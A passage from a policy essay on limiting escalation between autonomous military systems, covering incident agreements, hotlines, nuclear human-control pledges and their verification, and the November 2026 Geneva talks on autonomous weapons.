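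In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems, particularly at sea and in the air. They also considered having states mark autonomous vessels and aircraft so that others could recognise them, and keeping such systems out of certain areas. No states are publicly known to have concluded such an agreement.

The proposal addresses escalation between two systems more directly than almost any other. If states A and B in Deeks's underwater encounter had agreed on a sound signal that meant "leave this area", A's drones would not have needed to fire warning shots. The states could also have agreed on how closely their drones might approach each other and how to respond to jamming, and none of these agreements would have required either state to reveal its code.

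But the 1972 agreement relied on captains who could interpret a situation and whom an admiral could reprimand. Programmers would have to translate its successor into precise rules, replacing a phrase such as "a safe distance" with a number. The 1972 agreement also largely excluded submerged submarines. A state could also misuse the signals, for example to order another country's drones out of international waters.

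Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that diplomatic messages could take hours. A call is too slow to interrupt two systems that reply to each other every two seconds, but leaders can use it to explain the first exchange before either side orders a second.

States also have to use the hotlines they set up. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew about 124 kilometres into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. India publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, although the two armies had a hotline. Pakistan did not fire back. An automated defence could have waited for an explanation only if somebody had programmed it to. A state that links its systems could at least assign an officer to call the other side whenever one of those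 systems fires by mistake.

### Pledges on nuclear weapons, and what anyone can verify

States have come closest to agreeing on a limit to automation in the case of nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller find very little inclination anywhere to hand the decision to use them to a machine. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged at a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to maintain human control. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control.

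The pledges differ in scope. American policy promises a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision, which includes providing the president with information. The understanding between Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. It would allow software to detect an attack, judge it genuine and recommend a nuclear response, as long as a person gave the order. Erskine and Miller expect AI to increasingly influence leaders in this way.

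None of these pledges covers conventional strikes that could lead to a nuclear crisis, such as an automatic attack on missile-warning radars. The pledges are also political promises rather than treaties. Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments suggest that an automatic threat may make an opponent back down, so a desperate state would have a reason to abandon its pledge.

Other states can verify very little of this. Satellites can locate missile launchers and inspectors can count them, but neither can establish whether a launcher needs a person's approval to fire, because the difference may be one line of code. A state could also demonstrate a human-controlled version and install a different one later the same day. Even a visible crew is little proof of human control, as the dispute over Perimeter's officers shows.

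Behaviour is easier to check. If two navies agree that their drones will stay at least 500 metres apart, either side can record a violation and present it at the next meeting. Outsiders can also partly check limits on location, such as a promise to keep strike missiles at least 100 kilometres from a border.

Cryptography could make records more trustworthy after an incident. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces preserve evidence of human control for each attack. A state could compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record, and give only the hash to an international body. If a dispute followed, the state could release the record, and anyone could check it against the hash. This would help only after an attack, and it would show that nobody had changed the record since the state submitted the hash, but not that the record was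 true in the first place.

A pledge that nobody can verify may still have some effect within the state that makes it. Officers can cite it when they object to a new connection between systems, and legislators can ask ministers whether the government is keeping it.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

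Most states wanted a treaty. The legal news site Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating binding rules or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that international humanitarian law (IHL) already covers these weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

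*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. Løvold works for a group that supports a treaty, but his account gives the successive wordings. The first proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Friday night, supporters had accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Around two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were gone by half past three.

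The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether the instrument should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said the process should clarify which weapons the law already forbids and which ones states could regulate (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

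Both reactions are understandable. After more than ten years of discussion, the parties now have a text to write and a date. But Russia and the United States each kept a veto over the content and the legal form, so a binding protocol by 2028 looks unlikely unless one of them changes its policy and the other does not object.

Løvold concludes that governments serious about rules must pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions did this, completing treaties in 1997 and 2008 without the United States or Russia. A similar treaty could restrain its members and perhaps discourage others. It would have much less effect on an exchange between the linked defences of two states that had refused to sign.

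### Rules for weapons and rules for starting a war

Even a strong treaty might not deal with automatic counter-attack. Erskine and Miller describe a "regulatory blind spot" in international talks, which concentrate on how armed forces use AI once a war has begun and rarely consider its part in starting one. The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets. A political declaration on military AI, which 51 countries had endorsed by November 2023, calls for legal reviews under IHL, but that passage doesn't mention the rules on the resort to force.

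Erskine and Miller offer several reasons. Diplomats associate the harm with the weapon that kills and overlook software further back in the chain. Governments deliberate about war in secret and do not want outsiders to restrict how they do so. The danger also still seems speculative.

In September 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul. The blueprint lists miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks of military AI, and it mentions the UN Charter. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, and the Secretary-General reported on those views in June 2025.

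The gap in coverage is wider for software that advises leaders than for weapons that fire by themselves. If a treaty required a person to approve every attack on a ground target, the missile aimed at the depot could not be fired without that approval, whether or not a war had begun. The rule would not cover a hack-back, and it would probably exempt interception, which can also start a fight if it brings down a crewed aircraft.

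| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Does it address escalation between linked systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets and pauses for automatic strikes | Each state can adopt them alone | Yes, they limit that state's half of the exchange |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, under revision | Partly, through tests against adaptive opponents, but it is written for weapons rather than networks |
| Incidents agreement for autonomous systems | Proposed | Yes, for encounters that its rules foresee |
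| Hotlines | In use between some rivals | Only once people have time to talk |
| Nuclear human-control pledges | Political promises | Only at the final step to nuclear use |
| Geneva instrument | Due to be drafted in 2027 and 2028 | Undecided; a definition limited to single weapons would miss most of the problem |

The definition in the Geneva text could therefore matter as much as the text's legal status. If the definition covers only a device that identifies, selects and attacks a target, a state could argue that no part of its linked system qualifies, because the radar does not attack, the classification program has no weapon and the missile only flies to a coordinate. The drafters could close this gap by treating any connected set of sensors, software and weapons as one system if it can attack without a new human decision. Russia and the United States might resist, but the wording would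 not require either to give up automatic interception.
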